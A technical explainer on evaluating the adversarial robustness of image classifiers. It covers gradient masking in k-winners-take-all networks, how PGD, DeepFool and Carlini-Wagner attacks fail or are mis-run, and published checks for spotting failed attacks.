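Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, designed a network whose output jumps as the input changes. Each k-winners-take-all layer keeps its k largest values and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the input can change which values it keeps, so the network consists of many linear pieces that do not join up. AttackBench's C4 is a model of this kind, and DeepFool's optimality on it was only 0.9.

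Suppose that a layer has two units and k = 1. Brightening one pixel by δ gives the units the values

u₁ = 1 − 0.1δ and u₂ = 0.975 + δ.

Let f be the correct logit minus the wrong one, equal to 2u₁ when the first unit survives and −u₂ when the second does.

| δ | u₁ | u₂ | Surviving unit | f | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.975 | First | 2.000 | Correct |
| 0.02 | 0.998 | 0.995 | First | 1.996 | Correct |
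| 0.03 | 0.997 | 1.005 | Second | −1.005 | Wrong |
| 0.50 | 0.950 | 1.475 | Second | −1.475 | Wrong |

The label changes at δ ≈ 0.023, but DeepFool uses only the first linear piece, where f starts at 2 and has a slope of −0.2, so it estimates a distance of 2/0.2 = 10. If the pixel starts at mid-grey, clipping limits the change to 0.5. The label is wrong there, so DeepFool stops with a perturbation about 22 times as large as necessary.

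PGD with steps of 0.01 uses only the slope's sign and reaches a wrong label on its third step. Carlini–Wagner can also reach one in small steps if c is above about 0.23. In a real network, small steps give an attack many chances to land on a piece with a wrong label, but they do not guarantee success because the slope on one piece may point the wrong way.

Xiao and colleagues compared two ResNet-18 models, one that used ReLU and one that kept only the largest tenth of each layer's values. These are their accuracies without adversarial training, with L∞ limits of 0.031 for CIFAR-10 and 0.047 for SVHN, a set of house-number photographs.

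| Images | Activation | Clean | PGD | Carlini–Wagner | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ReLU | 92.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | k-winners-take-all | 89.3% | 13.3% | 27.9% | 55.6% |
| SVHN | ReLU | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.5% |
| SVHN | k-winners-take-all | 92.6% | 10.2% | 19.5% | 88.7% |

DeepFool lost far more of its effect than the other two attacks. Tramèr and colleagues note that DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner minimise the L2 size of the perturbation, whereas the experiment measured accuracy under an L∞ limit. This mismatch put both at a disadvantage to PGD, but it barely mattered on the ReLU networks.

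When Tramèr and colleagues ran PGD for 400 steps on the CIFAR-10 model, the loss fluctuated widely and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. They then estimated the average gradient around each image from 20,000 random perturbations and ran the attack for 100 steps using that average. Accuracy fell to 0% on the ordinary network and 0.16% on an adversarially trained one. The original paper had claimed 13.1% and 50.0%. The new layers had made adversarial perturbations harder to find but had not removed them. They also undid the benefit of adversarial training, since the equivalent ReLU network had kept 43.6% accuracy under the strongest attack in the original tests.

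### Training against FGSM can teach a network to beat only FGSM

The FGSM-trained network in *SORA* resisted FGSM but failed almost completely under PGD. It had a different kind of gradient masking, in which the gradient at the clean image could exist and be correct but still lead FGSM to a harmless point.

In the earlier single-pixel example, FGSM with ε = 0.3 jumped past the region of wrong labels to a point where the label was correct. Training on that image would do little to remove the wrong labels in between. A network can therefore lower its training loss by bending the loss surface so that FGSM overshoots, instead of moving the decision boundary further away.

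PGD tests more points inside the box, which makes this shortcut harder to learn. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* still warns against testing a model only with the attack used to train it, even if that attack is the strongest known. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, cites evidence that some settings of TRADES, a popular form of adversarial training, can also cause masking.

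Single-step training does not always fail. Fast adversarial training, which starts FGSM from a random point, produced a ResNet-18 that kept 43.6% accuracy under Yu and colleagues' rescaled version of PGD at ε = 8/255. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was nearly the same, at 43.2%, so there is little sign that the PGD result was due to a weak attack.

### An attack can find a wrong label and discard it

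Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues found in *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) that the versions of PGD in Foolbox, CleverHans, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox and Torchattacks returned the last image they tried, even if an earlier one had fooled the model.

In the single-pixel example, PGD with steps of 0.1 moves to 0.1, then 0.2, then back to 0.1, and so on. The label is wrong at 0.1 and correct at 0.2. If the attack returns only its last point, it would succeed with nine steps and fail with ten, although the ten-step run reaches the same adversarial example five times. Saving the best result would fix this without changing the search.

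An attack can also fail because it stops too soon. Pintor and colleagues reran the evaluations of several published defences on 100 images each and corrected the faults they found.

| Defence | Main fault in the evaluation | Original accuracy | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Saturation | 95% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | Unstable gradients, discarded successes, too few steps | 67% | 9% |
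| Ensemble of diverse networks | Only ten steps of PGD | 48% | 0% |
| JPEG compression | Attack ignored the compression | 74% | 1% |

Increasing PGD from 10 steps to 100 was enough for the attack to succeed against the ensemble. The JPEG evaluation had run DeepFool on the network without its compression step, then tested the altered images on the full system. DeepFool stops just beyond the decision boundary, so its images often fail to fool a slightly different model. PGD succeeded once it used an approximation of the compression's gradient and aimed for a high-confidence misclassification.

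### Checks that can expose a failed attack

Athalye and colleagues describe five warning signs of masked gradients, and *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends similar tests:

- PGD should do at least as much damage as FGSM, a test that the EVAISION experiment failed in 6 of its 15 combinations. Extra steps should not weaken PGD, and if doubling them makes it much stronger, the original run was too short.
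- A larger ε should never reduce the success rate.
- An attack with an unlimited budget should fool the model on every image, since it could replace the image with one from another class.
- Gradient-free attacks should not beat gradient-based ones. Researchers should check this image by image, because averages can hide cases where only the gradient-free attack works.
- Random sampling should not find adversarial examples that the gradient-based attack missed. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying at least 100,000 points.

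Some reported distances are too large to be the true minimum, whatever the attack. On MNIST, the median L2 distance from a digit to the most similar image of a different digit is less than 9, so if DeepFool or Carlini–Wagner produces a median distance above 9, the search has failed.

Pintor and colleagues turned several of these ideas into automatic checks. One flags a zero gradient or an error in computing it. Another samples 100 random points within an L2 distance of 0.001 of the image and flags the image if the loss at those points differs from its starting value by at least 10% on average. A third flags an attack if, over the last ten steps, its best loss improved by at least 1% of the total range.

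*When Normalization Selects the Sign* (2026) makes four such tests a condition for claiming robustness. PGD must succeed at a very high budget, reach a higher loss than a random perturbation, and do at least as well as a gradient-free attack, and the loss must rise with the budget. All 50 combinations of model and training run passed, but the researchers tested only one image for each. The last test is also weak, because they carry the best result from each budget forward to the next, so the reported loss cannot fall. Without this step, the loss rose steadily in only 35 of the 40 distinct cases.

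### What the checks cannot prove

A failed check shows that an attack went wrong, but not how much the error matters at the original budget. Pintor and colleagues tested six published defences with an unlimited version of Auto-PGD, and it failed on at least two of ten images for each. One of these networks was trained with extra unlabelled photographs. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and ε = 8/255 had left it with 59% accuracy on 100 images. In Yu and colleagues' later comparison, what appears to be the same network kept 59.7% accuracy under their rescaled attack and 59.5% under AutoAttack, so the unlimited attack's failure did not mean that the original estimate was far too high.

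The unlimited test can still identify a model that needs closer study. *Keep It Real* (2025) examined defences that compress an image before classifying it. With a high budget, 400 steps of PGD defeated all of them except Hyperprior, whose apparent robustness the researchers attribute to gradient masking.

Passing a check does not prove robustness either. *DRIFT* (2025) compares the slope that the software computes with one measured from the loss at two nearby points. This can catch an incorrect gradient, but it cannot show that the gradient is useful further away. In the two-unit example, measuring f at δ = −0.01 and δ = 0.01 gives a slope of −0.2, which matches the computed value. Measuring f at δ = −0.03 and δ = 0.03 gives about −50, because the jump lies between those points.

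Comparing PGD with gradient-free attacks has a similar limit. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* notes that gradient-free attacks do badly on models with random components, so PGD could beat them on those models and still miss many small harmful perturbations. The paper calls its own checklist neither necessary nor sufficient, because a useless defence could pass every item and a strong one could fail some.

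Tramèr and colleagues defeated a detector whose original evaluation had shown no clear warning signs. The detector added random noise to each image and rejected the image if the logits changed in an unusual way. It could detect PGD images because the classifier was excessively confident about them, and Carlini–Wagner images because they lay so close to the decision boundary that noise often changed their labels. Tramèr and colleagues instead used PGD to match the logits of an ordinary image from another class, while keeping the result stable under noise. All of the resulting images fooled the classifier and the detector caught none of them, although its designers had claimed a detection rate of 71.4%.

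A mathematical proof can show that no perturbation below a given size will change a model's prediction, but only for the particular images it covers. For most large networks, such proofs require too much computation or guarantee resistance only to very small perturbations.
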